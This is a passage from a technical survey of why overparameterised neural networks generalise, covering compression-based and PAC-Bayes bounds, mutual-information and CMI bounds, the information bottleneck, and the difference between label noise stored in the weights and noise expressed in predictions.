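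With small compute budgets, the direct model gave the shorter description, and its epiplexity at first rose as the budget grew. Finzi and colleagues attribute the rise to the model learning more of the patterns that move across the row and what happens when they collide. Above a certain budget, the step-by-step model suddenly gave the shorter description, and both the total description length and the epiplexity dropped sharply. It had probably learned the short rule, which makes learning the patterns unnecessary. The same data therefore contained much more structure for a learner with a moderate budget than for one with a large budget.

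Finzi and colleagues consider this case unusual and expect more compute to normally reveal more structure in natural data. The case is still a problem for the second premise of the container argument, that a training set contains a limited number of bits of regularity. That number can exceed the length of the program that produced the data, and it changes with the learner's computing time.

### Objections

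One objection is that epiplexity measures the learner as much as the data. The definition allows any program that runs within the time limit, but the estimates come from one family of networks trained with one method. A different architecture might find the same pattern with less training, which would lower the estimate. *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance* (2026) argues that such measurements are closer to an ordinary description-length score than to the formal quantity. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge these sources of error but expect large differences between datasets to remain despite them.

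The amount of structure proven to exist is also much smaller than the amount estimated in real data. Assuming that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, Finzi and colleagues prove that some datasets have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their size. For a trillion bits, that logarithm is about 40, while the estimates are in the billions.

A large amount of structure is not necessarily useful for a particular task. The best evidence that it often is comes from *PRECOCIAL* (2026), which used 26 programs to generate artificial training data. Models that first trained on data with higher epiplexity tended to predict Wikipedia text better after further training, with a rank correlation of −0.64 between epiplexity and test perplexity, a measure of prediction error. The final loss on the artificial data, which estimates the noise in the data, had a correlation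 of only −0.08 with test perplexity. But epiplexity was a poorer guide within a single search for better programs. In two of three searches, the final program gave better predictions than an earlier one with higher epiplexity.

The most serious difficulty for the container account is comparing these estimates with capacity. The scaling-law formula gives about 620 gigabits of structure for the 15 trillion tokens in the earlier example. The formula does not include model size, so the estimate is the same for a model with 8 billion parameters, where it amounts to 78 bits per parameter, far more than a 16-bit or 32-bit number can hold. The constants come from shorter training runs, and the prequential method overestimates, but the figure may also include information that the model learned and later lost. Qiu and colleagues note that even their stricter code can only get longer during training,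 even if the model forgets. Epiplexity estimates from long training runs therefore cannot be compared directly with the number of bits the finished weights can store.

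## Guarantees based on compressed size instead of parameter count

A code for a trained model also limits how much worse the model can do on new data than on its training data. If the code is L bits long and the n training examples are independent, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the examples,

test error ≤ training error + √[ (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ]

This bound has the same form as the VC bound, but L depends only on the classifier that training produced, while V is a property of the whole class of classifiers. Two networks with the same architecture can therefore have very different guarantees.

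### Deriving the bound

The proof gives every possible model its own share of δ, the probability that the guarantee fails.

1. Take one model h, chosen before anyone sees the data. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that its test error exceeds its training error by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²).
2. Allow this model a failure probability of δ × 2^(−L(h)), where L(h) is the length of its code. Models with short codes get larger shares.
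3. Set the chance from step 1 equal to this share and take logarithms, which gives 2nε² = L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ). Solving for ε gives the square root in the bound.
4. Add up the failure probabilities of all the models. The chance that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their chances (the union bound), which here is δ times the sum of 2^(−L(h)).

That sum is at most 1 as long as no codeword is the beginning of another. If you toss a fair coin until the results spell out a codeword, a particular codeword of L bits comes up with probability 2^(−L). Only one codeword can come up first, so these probabilities add up to at most 1. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, no model exceeds its own margin, and the margin holds for whichever model training ends with, however many it searches through.

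The earlier argument for M classifiers is the special case in which each gets an equal share, δ/M. As with the two-part code, the codewords must be fixed before the data arrive.

The table shows the guaranteed gap for 1.2 million training examples, roughly the size of ImageNet, with δ = 0.05.

| Code for the model | Bits | Guaranteed gap |
|---|---|---|
| 25 million parameters at 32 bits each | 800 million | 15.2 |
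| 25 million parameters at 4 bits each | 100 million | 5.4 |
| A shorter code | 100,000 | 0.17 |
| A code short enough for a gap of 0.1 | 34,600 | 0.10 |

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the first two rows guarantee nothing. Guaranteeing a gap below 1 requires fewer than about 2.9 bits of code per training example, and guaranteeing a gap of 0.1 requires 0.029 bits. The number of parameters matters only if it lengthens the code.

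The bound can differ between memorisation and learning. If a network has memorised n random yes-or-no labels, anyone with the inputs can use it to recover all the labels, so its code must average at least n bits. The bound on the gap between training error and true error is then at least √(ln 2 / 2), or 0.59, which is consistent with the true error of 50%. On true labels the code may be much shorter, and the bound much tighter.

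### A distribution over models

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") extend this argument from one model to a probability distribution over models. One chooses a distribution P over the weights before seeing the data and a distribution Q after training. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from P to Q replaces L ln 2, apart from small logarithmic terms. If Q assigns all its probability to a single network, and P gives that network probability 2^(−L), the divergence equals L ln 2.

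A broad Q shortens the description for the same reason that noisy weights did for Hinton and van Camp. If many nearby settings of the weights predict equally well, the description doesn't have to specify which one to use. But the guarantee covers only the average error of networks drawn at random from Q.

In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) used this method to get the first meaningful guarantees for networks with many more parameters than examples. They trained fully connected networks on 55,000 handwritten digits to tell 0–4 from 5–9. They then ran gradient descent on the bound itself for 200,000 steps, starting from the trained weights and adjusting the mean and variance of every weight. They centred P on the network's random starting weights, which are known before training and are closer to the trained weights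 than zero is.

The table converts their divergences to bits. The test errors are for networks with weights drawn from Q.

| Network | Parameters | Bits in the weights | Test error | Guaranteed test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 600 units | 471,000 | 7,400 | 3.4% | 16.1% |
| Three hidden layers of 600 units | 1,193,000 | 11,300 | 3.2% | 20.1% |
| Two hidden layers of 1,200 units | 2,384,000 | 12,300 | 3.5% | 22.3% |
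| One hidden layer of 600 units, random labels | 472,000 | 290,000 | 50.3% | None (gap above 1) |

The smallest network has 471,000 parameters, but its weights contain only 7,400 bits by this measure, or about one bit for every 60 parameters. For a network with five times as many parameters, the guaranteed upper limit on error is only six percentage points higher. By contrast, the best known upper limit on the smallest network's VC dimension was 26 million, over 400 times the number of training images.

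The guarantees are still about five times the measured error, even though Dziugaite and Roy used a tighter inequality than the square-root bound, which would give about 24% in the first row instead of 16.1%. The guarantees also apply to the networks with random weights, not to the network produced by ordinary training, whose test error was 1.8%.

### Compressing image classifiers

Compressing a network during or after training also shortens its code. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) used a standard compression procedure to guarantee an error of at most 96.5% on ImageNet, where guessing gives 99.9%. The paper estimates that a sharp guarantee would require compressing a network with 10% training error and 30% test error to about 30 kilobytes, a tenth of the size the paper achieved. By the simple formula above, 30 kilobytes would give a gap of 0.27 and guarantee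 an error of at most 37%.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, compressed networks much further by restricting training to a random subspace. They write the network's D weights as

θ = θ₀ + Pw

where θ₀ is the random starting point, P is a fixed random matrix (not the distribution P above) and w is a list of d numbers, with d much smaller than D. Training changes only w. A receiver with the same random seed can rebuild θ₀ and P, so the code needs to contain only w. Lotfi and colleagues also round the entries of w to a few levels, which the network learns during training, and use shorter codewords for the more common levels.

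Suppose w has 3,000 entries, each takes 2.5 bits on average, and listing the levels takes another 200 bits. The whole network then takes 7,700 bits, whether it has one million weights or one hundred million. With 50,000 training images, the guaranteed gap is about 0.23. A smaller d would shorten the code but raise the training error, so Lotfi and colleagues choose d to minimize the sum of the training error and the guaranteed gap.

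The table gives their guaranteed error rates for five image collections.

| Images | Error from guessing | Guarantee, P fixed before all data | Guarantee, P trained on part of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 90% | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 90% | 32.8% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 58.2% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99% | 94.6% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet | 99.9% | 93.5% | 40.9% |

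The guarantees in the last column look much better but explain less about generalisation. For these, a network first trains on some of the examples, and the bound accounts only for how much it changes afterwards. Lotfi and colleagues show that testing the network from that first stage on the remaining examples gives a guarantee about as good or better. This amounts to measuring error on held-out data, which works for any model and does not show why the model predicts well. They therefore argue that only the guarantees in the other columns help explain generalisation.

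Those guarantees do depend on structure in the data. On CIFAR-10, they got worse when Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the pixels and better when training started from a pretrained network. On rotated digits, they were better for a network with built-in rotation symmetry.

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, dispute the explanation. They recomputed the bound for training sets of different sizes and found that the code length hardly changed as data were added, on either handwritten digits or CIFAR-10. The compressed network's training error was large and rose with more data until it was close to the test error. The guarantee was therefore tight mainly because the compressed network fitted its training set poorly. In their view, the bound measures how good the compression is more than it explains why the original network, which fits its training set almost perfectly, predicts well. The code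 length may have stayed nearly constant partly because of the choice of d, which largely determines the number of bits before training begins.

A bound that does not depend on the trained weights did better in Zhang and Louis's tests. If a fraction 2^(−L) of random weight settings fits the training labels, taking Q to be P restricted to those settings gives a description of L bits. This bound ranked the image collections in the right order of difficulty and got steadily worse as more labels were corrupted. Zhang and Louis estimated L with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that approximates extremely wide networks, so the estimate leaves out any benefit a network gets from learning its own features.

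### Language models and their training tokens

The simple bound does not apply directly to language models. The tokens in a document depend on each other, and the loss on a token has no upper limit, because a model can give the correct token a probability close to zero. Two papers from 2024 with Sanae Lotfi as first author addressed both problems. The earlier one treated whole documents as the independent examples and limited the loss by mixing the model's predictions with a little random guessing. But language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents, so the models had to be compressed more than a hundredfold, which made their predictions much worse. The later paper replaced documents with tokens, which are far more numerous.

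Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, improved the bound for tokens. They studied models trained with about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. Suppose a model has N parameters rounded to b bits each, D training tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens. Its code length per training token, in natural units, is almost exactly

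C = (N/D) × b × ln 2

and the bound is

expected loss ≤ training loss + C ln V + √(2C) + Σ√C + rounding loss

where Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token. Earlier bounds multiplied the largest term, ln V, by √C instead of C, which is much worse when C is small. The table gives the sizes of the added terms in a typical case worked out by Finzi and colleagues, with 50,000 possible tokens and 3 bits per parameter.

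| Term | Reason for it | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| C ln V | Length of the model's code | 1.8 |
| √(2C) | Mixing in random guessing | 0.7 |
| Rounding loss | Fewer bits per parameter | 0.1 |
| Σ√C | Variation in the loss | 0.05 |

The total is about 2.6 bits per token. Adding the training loss of 2.9 bits gives a guarantee of about 5.5 bits, which is far better than the 15.6 bits of random guessing but nearly twice the training loss.

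Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound on Pythia, a family of openly available models, with each parameter rounded to 4 bits. The guarantee improved as the models grew, mainly because the training loss fell. The bound's largest term stayed constant because the number of bits per training token was constant. They left out the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, because the rounding did not work on it.

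The bound is easier to satisfy when a model is trained on much more data. The model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens discussed earlier has only 0.002 bits of code per token at 4 bits per parameter. With the same vocabulary and a Σ of 0.3, about the same as Pythia's, the added terms come to roughly 0.1 bits per token, plus the rounding loss, so the old argument from limited capacity works here even when every parameter is counted.

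The guarantee compares the training loss with the loss expected if each next token were drawn again while the text before it stayed the same. This is narrower than a guarantee about the loss on new documents, and Finzi and colleagues point out that generalization to whole new texts still needs an explanation.

Fine-tuning can make the code even shorter, because the original model is fixed before the new data arrive and doesn't count toward the code's length. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) train small adapters for language models that judge whether other models' answers are safe. In one setting, the adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model has a two-bit number for each of 32 layers and a 16-bit scale per layer that converts the number into a weight. Sharing one scale between all the layers cuts the description from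 576 bits to 80. With 1,000 labeled examples, a number chosen here for illustration, the gap for an 80-bit adapter is guaranteed to be at most about 0.18, including the few extra bits that mark the end of its code. At 576 bits, the limit would be about 0.45. Across five base models and four benchmarks, Lamb and colleagues found that the complexity of the adapter mattered more to the guarantee than the size of the base model.

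### Recording only the teacher's choices

Rounding the parameters gives a code whose length grows with their number, however little the network has learned. The prequential code avoids this but has to encode all the noise in the training data. The requential code of Qiu and colleagues avoids both problems. It encodes a student network that trains on batches it generated itself. A teacher selects the batches, and the sender records only the selections. The receiver can therefore rebuild the trained student without receiving its weights, the real data or the teacher.

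The student proposes the batches, but the accepted ones must follow the teacher's probabilities. For example, suppose the student gives a coin a one-half probability of heads and the teacher gives it nine tenths. The teacher accepts every proposed head but only one in nine tails. Out of 18 proposals, it accepts about nine heads and one tail, which matches its own probability of nine tenths. A more efficient rule shortens the record of each choice to roughly the divergence between teacher and student.

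Finding that candidate would take far too long for a real network, because the number of candidates to search doubles with every bit of divergence. Qiu and colleagues therefore train the student directly on samples from the teacher and add up the divergences, without ever writing the code out. This takes about 2.3 times as much computation as ordinary training. The guarantee requires only that the code exists, and they prove that its length is very likely to be close to the sum. They estimate the difference at under 1% for a model with 100 million parameters.

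Two further steps shorten the code. The sender averages the teacher's weights over recent training steps, which removes fluctuations that the student would otherwise have to follow. The sender also occasionally resets the teacher to the student and trains it on real data until it recovers its earlier loss. The new teacher usually differs less from the student than the old one did.

### What the shorter codes reveal

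Qiu and colleagues compared codes for models with 100 million parameters trained on 2 billion tokens. The requential code took less than 4 bits per parameter, while the prequential code took more than the 32 bits a computer uses to store each parameter.

Qiu and colleagues trained models with up to a billion parameters on web text and found that the more parameters a model had, the fewer bits its code needed to reach the smallest model's final test loss. A larger model learns more from each token, so it reaches a given loss after fewer of the teacher's choices. Ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks, gave the same result. With two, four and eight networks of 77 million parameters each, the code needed to match a single network's final loss got shorter with each doubling.

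This is direct evidence against using parameter count to measure what a model has stored. However, decoding a larger model takes more computation, and Qiu and colleagues note that this probably accounts for part of the saving. They suggest that a small model might also get a shorter code if a larger one were used to help encode its training data.

The guarantees improve with size as well. With 2 billion characters of web text, the guaranteed loss fell from 2.18 to 1.99 bits per character as the model grew from 1.7 million to 247 million parameters. Codes that used 4 bits per parameter gave worse guarantees as models grew on the same data, even assuming that rounding did no harm. When the number of tokens grew in proportion to the number of parameters, the requential code's length per parameter fell steadily. If that trend continued, the guaranteed gap would shrink towards zero.

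The same bound can get worse during training. Qiu and colleagues trained a model with repeated passes over the same 100 million tokens. Its training loss kept falling, but the code grew enough to outweigh that improvement, so the bound was best after about one pass. The parameter count stayed fixed, so a code based on it would not have grown. The size of the effect is less certain because the code cannot shrink when the model forgets.

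Text ranked above images and random strings in learnable structure when measured with the same code after one pass through 5 billion tokens of each. Simple repeating strings also gave very short codes. The prequential code was similar in length for text, images and random strings because most of it encoded the data's entropy.

All of these guarantees apply to the student. An ordinary network trained on real data corresponds to the teacher, whose code might be longer than the student's. One can regard the student as a compressed copy of the teacher, but like any such copy it makes somewhat different predictions, so a guarantee for the student does not carry over to the teacher.

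### Wilson's case against the mystery

Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that bounds of this kind already explain why networks with spare capacity predict well. In Wilson's view, a model flexible enough to fit anything can still avoid overfitting, provided it is biased toward simple solutions among those that fit the data. Wilson calls this a soft inductive bias, as opposed to a hard restriction on what the model can represent.

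The main example is a high-degree polynomial whose training objective adds a penalty of γ^j × w_j² for the coefficient w_j of degree j, with γ greater than 1. The penalty grows with degree, so the fit uses high-degree terms only when the data require them. If the points lie on a straight line, the polynomial becomes a straight line, however many other coefficients it has. On three regression problems of increasing complexity, Wilson compared a penalised polynomial of degree 15 with unpenalised polynomials of degree 15 and degree 2. The penalised one did as well as or better than both at every training set size. A penalised polynomial of degree 150 fitted simple curves sensibly and could also fit pure noise exactly.

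This is a clear counterexample to the regularity version of the container claim. The polynomial has far more capacity than the regularity needs, but the extra capacity goes unused when the data are simple. Wilson also shows that a Gaussian process reproduces the results of Zhang and colleagues' experiment with partly random labels on CIFAR-10. It fits every label, and its test error rises gradually as more of them are wrong, so neither behaviour is peculiar to neural networks.

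The formal part of Wilson's argument relies on the compression bound, which depends only on the solution a model reached, whereas VC dimension and Rademacher complexity penalise a model for being able to fit noise. In Dziugaite and Roy's results, the guarantee is meaningful on true labels and empty on random ones, as Zhang and colleagues require of any measure of generalisation. Wilson adds that larger networks often compress better, so more parameters can improve the guarantee.

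The guarantees are weaker than Wilson's account suggests. To show that the bounds can be tight, Wilson cites Lotfi and colleagues' guarantee of at most 16.6% error on CIFAR-10. That guarantee uses a P trained on part of the data, an approach Lotfi and colleagues consider uninformative about generalisation. Without that training, their guarantee is at most 58.2% error.

More importantly, the bound takes a short code as given and does not explain why training found a model that has one. Someone wrote the preference for simplicity into the polynomial's objective by hand, but nobody does this explicitly for a network. Wilson acknowledges that it is an open question why larger models seem to prefer simpler solutions, and discusses several possible answers, such as simple solutions taking up more of the space of possible weights. Finzi and colleagues say much the same of their own result. The training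 curve shows that a model contains little information, but not why the curve has that shape.

Wilson's argument therefore resolves the apparent contradiction: a network with millions of parameters can predict well without violating any theorem because its usable description may be short. For a new kind of data, the bound can show whether training has produced such a network, but it can't be used to predict this before training.

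### A limit when the labels are noisy

Wilson also says that these bounds describe benign overfitting. This is right for a network that could fit noise but is trained on clean data. A calculation with the sharpest form of the bound shows that it is only partly right for a network that has fitted wrong labels.

For a model with no training errors, one can replace Hoeffding's inequality with an exact probability. A model that is wrong on a fraction p of all cases gets n independent examples right with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to the model's share of the failure probability, δ × 2^(−L), gives

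test error ≤ 1 − δ^(1/n) × 2^(−L/n)

Now suppose chance flips one yes-or-no label in ten and a network fits them all. Its code must contain the noise, because anyone with the code and the inputs can recover every label. On average, L is therefore at least 0.469n bits. Even if the underlying rule takes almost no bits, the guarantee approaches

1 − 2^(−0.469) ≈ 28%

as the training set grows. A broad distribution over networks does not help if all of them fit every label, since each still reveals the noise. The figure matches the limit that Manoj and Srebro proved for the shortest program that fits noisy labels.

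The network's actual error could be close to 10%, the lowest that any predictor can reach. A bound based on code length cannot certify this, however good the compression, because the code includes all the noise in the weights, even noise that does not affect predictions on new inputs.

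## Noise stored in the weights and noise that reaches predictions

A network that fits wrong labels has to store them, so a guarantee based on code length cannot certify that the network predicts well. But stored noise does harm only if it changes the network's answers on new inputs. The fourth premise of the container argument assumes that stored noise changes these answers. Testing this premise requires measuring how much noise the weights contain separately from how much of that noise affects predictions.

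### What the weights reveal about the sample

Write S for a training sample of n independent examples and W for the weights that training produces from it. The mutual information I(W;S) measures how much the weights reveal about the sample. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, proved that it limits the generalisation gap:

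average gap ≤ √[ 2σ² I(W;S) / n ]

The average is over training samples and any randomness in training. I(W;S) is measured in nats. The number σ limits how much a fixed model's loss varies from one example to another. For an error that is either 0 or 1, σ is at most 1/2.

To see where the bound comes from, pair each model with a sample it did not train on. That sample is new data for the model, so on average the model's error on it equals its true error. Training pairs each model with its own sample instead, and I(W;S) measures how far this pairing departs from a random one. A standard inequality then limits the average gap, for any positive number λ, to

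I(W;S)/λ + λσ²/2n

The sum is smallest at λ = √(2n I(W;S))/σ, which gives the bound. If a model ignores its data, the mutual information is zero and so is the average gap. Xu and Raginsky's result therefore suggests limiting the mutual information between the weights and the sample, for example by adding noise during training.

I(W;S) cannot exceed the average length of a code for the weights, so this bound can be tighter than one based on a particular code. But it is much harder to evaluate because, as Yang and colleagues point out, it requires estimating mutual information for extremely high-dimensional weights.

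The mutual information can also be infinite in easy problems. Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, give the example of an algorithm that outputs the average of some Gaussian measurements. The average is a real number with unlimited digits that all depend on the sample, so it carries infinite information about the sample even though only the first few digits matter.

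### Why the bound cannot rank interpolators

Even when I(W;S) is finite, it includes all the label noise that the model has fitted. Nikolaou (2026) calculates this part exactly in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*. An interpolating model reproduces every training label, so its weights must store all nH(Y|X) bits of label noise in the sample, regardless of its architecture or how well it predicts.

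Flipping each yes-or-no label with probability 0.1 adds 0.469 bits of noise per label, or 0.325 nats. The bound on the gap is then at least √(0.325/2), or 40 percentage points, however large the training set. An interpolator that predicts almost as well as possible has a gap of about 10 points. Two interpolators may have different values of I(W;S), because their weights may contain different amounts of information about the inputs, but the noise term is the same for both and grows in proportion to n.

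Stopping slightly short of a perfect fit reduces the noise stored in the weights only slightly. A result by Harutyunyan and colleagues, which Nikolaou sharpens, implies that a model with 1% training error still stores at least 0.388 of the 0.469 bits.

### Guessing which examples were in the training set

Steinke and Zakynthinou avoid infinite values by measuring only how much the weights reveal about which examples were in the training set. They start with n pairs of examples and toss a fair coin for each pair to decide which member goes into the training set. Conditional mutual information (CMI) is the amount of information the trained model provides about the coin tosses to someone who can see all 2n examples. It is at most n bits. If that person can identify k of the training examples from the model but learns nothing about the others, the CMI is k bits, even if each example contains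 infinitely many digits.

For losses between 0 and 1, Steinke and Zakynthinou prove that the average gap is at most √(2 × CMI/n), with CMI again measured in nats. They also show that low VC dimension and several other conditions known to give good generalisation imply low CMI, so one quantity covers results that previously needed separate proofs.

However, CMI still gives an upper bound on the gap between training and test error. When one label in ten is flipped, that gap is at least 10 percentage points for any interpolator, so the bound must be at least that large. Every interpolator must therefore have a CMI of at least 0.005n nats, where n is the number of training examples. CMI grows in proportion to the training set whether the interpolator predicts well or badly.

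Nikolaou concludes that CMI cannot separate the two. The calculation shows something weaker, because two quantities can both grow in proportion to n at different rates. If an interpolator gets one member of a pair wrong, the other member must have been the training example, so a model that makes more test errors tends to reveal more coin tosses. CMI may therefore still rank interpolators, but by their total test error, including the part no model can avoid.

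### Information that has no effect

Noisy labels are not the only harmless information that weights can hold. Livni (2023), in *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds*, studies a task in which each example is a point with d coordinates and the learner must find the point with the smallest average squared distance to new examples. Averaging the training points works well, and the number of examples needed does not depend on d. Yet Livni proves that for any learner with excess risk ε after m examples, there is a distribution of points for which the output contains information of order at least

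d / (ε⁵ m⁶)

ignoring logarithmic factors. With 100 examples and an excess risk of 0.01, this is of order d/100. As d grows, the mutual-information bound becomes vacuous while the problem stays just as easy.

*Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods* (Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, 2022) shows how such information can get into the weights. Each example is a long string of random bits. With ten training examples, the strings have 153,600 positions, and about 150 of these will be zero in all ten strings by chance. Gradient descent moves the weights at those positions a small, recognisable distance from zero. A new string almost certainly has a one in at least one of these positions, so anyone looking at the weights can tell the training examples from new ones. The movement barely affects the loss, and the true generalization gap shrinks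 as 1/√n, but the CMI bound does not shrink.

Haghifam and colleagues prove that adding random noise to the weights also fails, because there are so many weights that enough noise to hide the marked positions would ruin the predictions. PAC-Bayes bounds fail on the same example.

In these worst cases, the number of weights is exponential in the number of examples, and Haghifam and colleagues note that information-based bounds have given meaningful guarantees for networks trained with added noise. But the difficulty extends beyond gradient descent. Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024) prove in *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization* that in similar problems, every learner with excess risk ε must have a CMI of order at least 1/ε². The best possible excess risk is of order 1/√n, so a learner that achieves it has a CMI of order n, which is the maximum up to a constant factor.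 Accurate learning in these problems therefore requires weights that reveal much of the training set.

### The information bottleneck

Another theory concerns compression in a network's internal activity rather than its weights. In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that networks first fit their labels and then enter a compression phase, in which the hidden layers lose information about the inputs, and argued that this loss improves generalisation. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, found that the compression phase depended on the type of unit. It appeared with tanh units, whose output levels off at both ends, but not with linear units or ReLUs. It also appeared without the randomness of small-batch training, which the theory had treated as its cause. According to *Information Bottleneck* (2021), the theory's defenders replied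 that Saxe and colleagues had estimated mutual information incorrectly. Mutual information is hard to estimate, but the review *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) describes two networks with no compression and very different test performance, and another that compressed its inputs but still had a large generalisation gap. Compression of the inputs is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for good predictions. Later versions of the theory add a term for how much the trained layers depend on the training set, which brings the theory back to the information in the weights.

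### Storage and expression

Nikolaou proposes measuring the effect of the training sample on predictions directly. Fix a new input x, retrain the learner many times on fresh samples, and record its answer at x each time. The expressed information is the entropy of those answers:

V(x) = H(prediction at x)

V(x) equals the mutual information between the prediction at x and the training sample together with the random seed. It is zero if every sample leads to the same answer, and 1 bit if half the samples lead to yes and half to no. Storage, by contrast, is the label noise held in the weights.

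Nikolaou's main example has one useful input feature, a number from 0 to 7, and 16 irrelevant random bits. The correct label is yes for numbers of 4 or more. Each label has a 0.2 probability of being flipped when the number is even and 0.1 when it is odd, so the lowest possible error is 15% and the label noise is 0.595 bits per example. With 4,096 training examples, an interpolator stores about 2,437 bits of noise. The table compares five learners that fit their training labels, except for a few identical inputs with conflicting labels.

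| Learner | Answer on a new input | Expressed information (bits) | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorise-and-smooth | Majority label among training examples with the same useful feature | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| Random forest | Vote of many decision trees | 0.045 | 0.005 |
| Gradient boosting | Sum of many trees, each correcting the previous ones | 0.406 | 0.064 |
| Nearest neighbour | Label of the closest training example | 0.642 | 0.125 |
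| Single full-depth tree | Label of the matching branch | 0.660 | 0.131 |

The excess risks differ by a factor of more than 100, although the learners store practically the same amount of noise. Nikolaou built the memorise-and-smooth learner to show this as plainly as possible. It keeps a table of all its training labels and uses the table only when an input exactly matches a training example. Very few new inputs do, so the wrong labels almost never affect its predictions.

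The nearest-neighbour rule copies one noisy label for each prediction. If labels flip at random with probability p, its error rate is close to 2p(1 − p) once the training set is large. Manoj and Srebro found the same error rate for the shortest program that fits noisy labels. More data does not reduce the nearest-neighbour error, because the copied label is just as likely to be flipped.

### From expressed information to excess risk

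For two classes, Nikolaou derives an exact formula for excess risk. Suppose the label at some input is yes with probability 0.9. Answering yes is wrong 10% of the time and answering no is wrong 90% of the time, so each departure from the best answer adds 80 percentage points of error. In general, with η(x) for the probability of yes,

excess risk = average of |2η(x) − 1| × (chance that the prediction at x is not the best answer)

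The expressed information determines how often the learner departs from its most frequent answer. If it departs in 5% of retrainings, V(x) is 0.286 bits. The excess risk at this input is then 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 if the most frequent answer is also the best one, but 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 if it is wrong, even though V(x) is the same. Nikolaou calls the error that comes from a wrong most frequent answer modal bias. Unless the classes are exactly tied at some inputs, a learner's excess risk approaches zero as its data grow if and only if its expressed information and modal bias both approach zero.

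Across 120 combinations of learner, sample size and noise level in the same example, the rank correlation with excess risk was 0.96 for expressed information and 0.14 for training error. Modal bias was small for the interpolators at moderate noise, so nearly all of their excess risk came from expression. A majority vote of independently trained copies rapidly removes expression but cannot correct modal bias, which is consistent with the random forest's advantage over a single tree.

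Fitting noise with a flexible model is not always harmless, because the noise can reach the model's predictions. In a small network with 512 hidden units, trained to interpolate, excess risk rose from 0.051 to 0.075 and expressed information from 0.35 to 0.47 bits as the training set grew from 256 to 4,096 examples.

The decomposition is also less new than its terms suggest. For two classes, expressed information is a rescaled version of older measures of variance, as Nikolaou shows in detail. It includes all variation between training samples, so a learner with few examples may express a lot of information even if every label is correct. The decomposition shows whether the sample affects predictions, but it does not explain why only some learners keep noise out of their predictions.

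### Choosing a model without held-out labels

To estimate expressed information from one dataset, Nikolaou splits the training set into two halves and trains each candidate model once on each half, then picks the candidate whose two copies agree most on unlabelled inputs. The main test used 15 small datasets, three kinds of artificial label noise and five random seeds, for 225 cases. The table shows how many percentage points higher the chosen model's error on clean test labels was than the best candidate's, on average. Compute is relative to the simplest method, which trains on 80% of the data and tests on the rest.

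| Selection method | Needs held-out labels | Cost | Six interpolating candidates | All 19 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single held-out set | Yes | 1.00 | 1.36 | 3.26 |
| Two-fold cross-validation | Yes | 1.24 | 0.98 | 2.13 |
| Lowest estimated CMI | Yes | 1.24 | 0.80 | 8.91 |
| Lowest expressed information | No | 1.25 | 0.55 | 7.48 |
| Five-fold cross-validation | Yes | 4.99 | 0.56 | 1.96 |

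Cross-validation trains on part of the data, tests on the rest, and then rotates the parts. Expressed information ranked the six interpolating candidates as well as five-fold cross-validation did, with a quarter of the computation. CMI was also of some use for ranking them. With two fits per candidate, its estimate for an interpolator depends only on how often the fitted copies make mistakes on held-out examples, so it behaved much like two-fold cross-validation.

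The last column shows the method's main failure. The full set of 19 includes rigid models, such as strongly regularised linear ones, whose answers barely change with the training sample. Their expressed information is therefore low even when their answers are wrong. Nikolaou tried discarding candidates that did not interpolate, but in 85% of cases this removed the best one, usually a regularised model that had left the wrong labels unfitted. In this experiment, it was often better to leave noise unfitted, even when a model could reproduce it without harm.

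Label noise that mostly affects one class causes another failure. Suppose 40% of true "no" labels randomly become "yes", but true "yes" labels never change. "Yes" then becomes the majority label wherever its true probability exceeds about 17%, instead of 50%. Every flexible candidate model learns this shifted boundary, so their predictions are stable and wrong in the same places. Validation on labels with the same noise cannot detect the problem either. This noise worsens predictions even for a model that memorises nothing, so its harm has little to do with spare capacity.

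Nikolaou partly repairs both failures by also checking how far each candidate's usual answer differs from the majority vote of all candidates. This lowered the extra error among the interpolating candidates to 0.33 points. Among all 19 candidates, cross-validation corrected for the estimated label noise still had the lowest extra error, at 1.49 points. The datasets had at most 2,000 examples each and the networks were small, so nobody yet knows how well the method works for large networks.

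### When accuracy requires memorising single examples

In the cases so far, memorising labels at best did no harm. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) argues that memorising them is sometimes necessary for accurate predictions. The argument has four premises.

1. Each class is a mixture of subpopulations, such as bird species photographed from different angles, and many of them are rare.
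2. A learner cannot predict well on some subpopulations until it has seen an example from them.
3. A training set contains many subpopulations that appear in it exactly once.
4. From a single example, a learner cannot tell whether its subpopulation is common enough to matter or so rare that it will hardly ever appear again.

A learner that does not fit isolated examples will miss some subpopulations that matter. To avoid this, it has to fit every isolated example, including outliers that bring no benefit.

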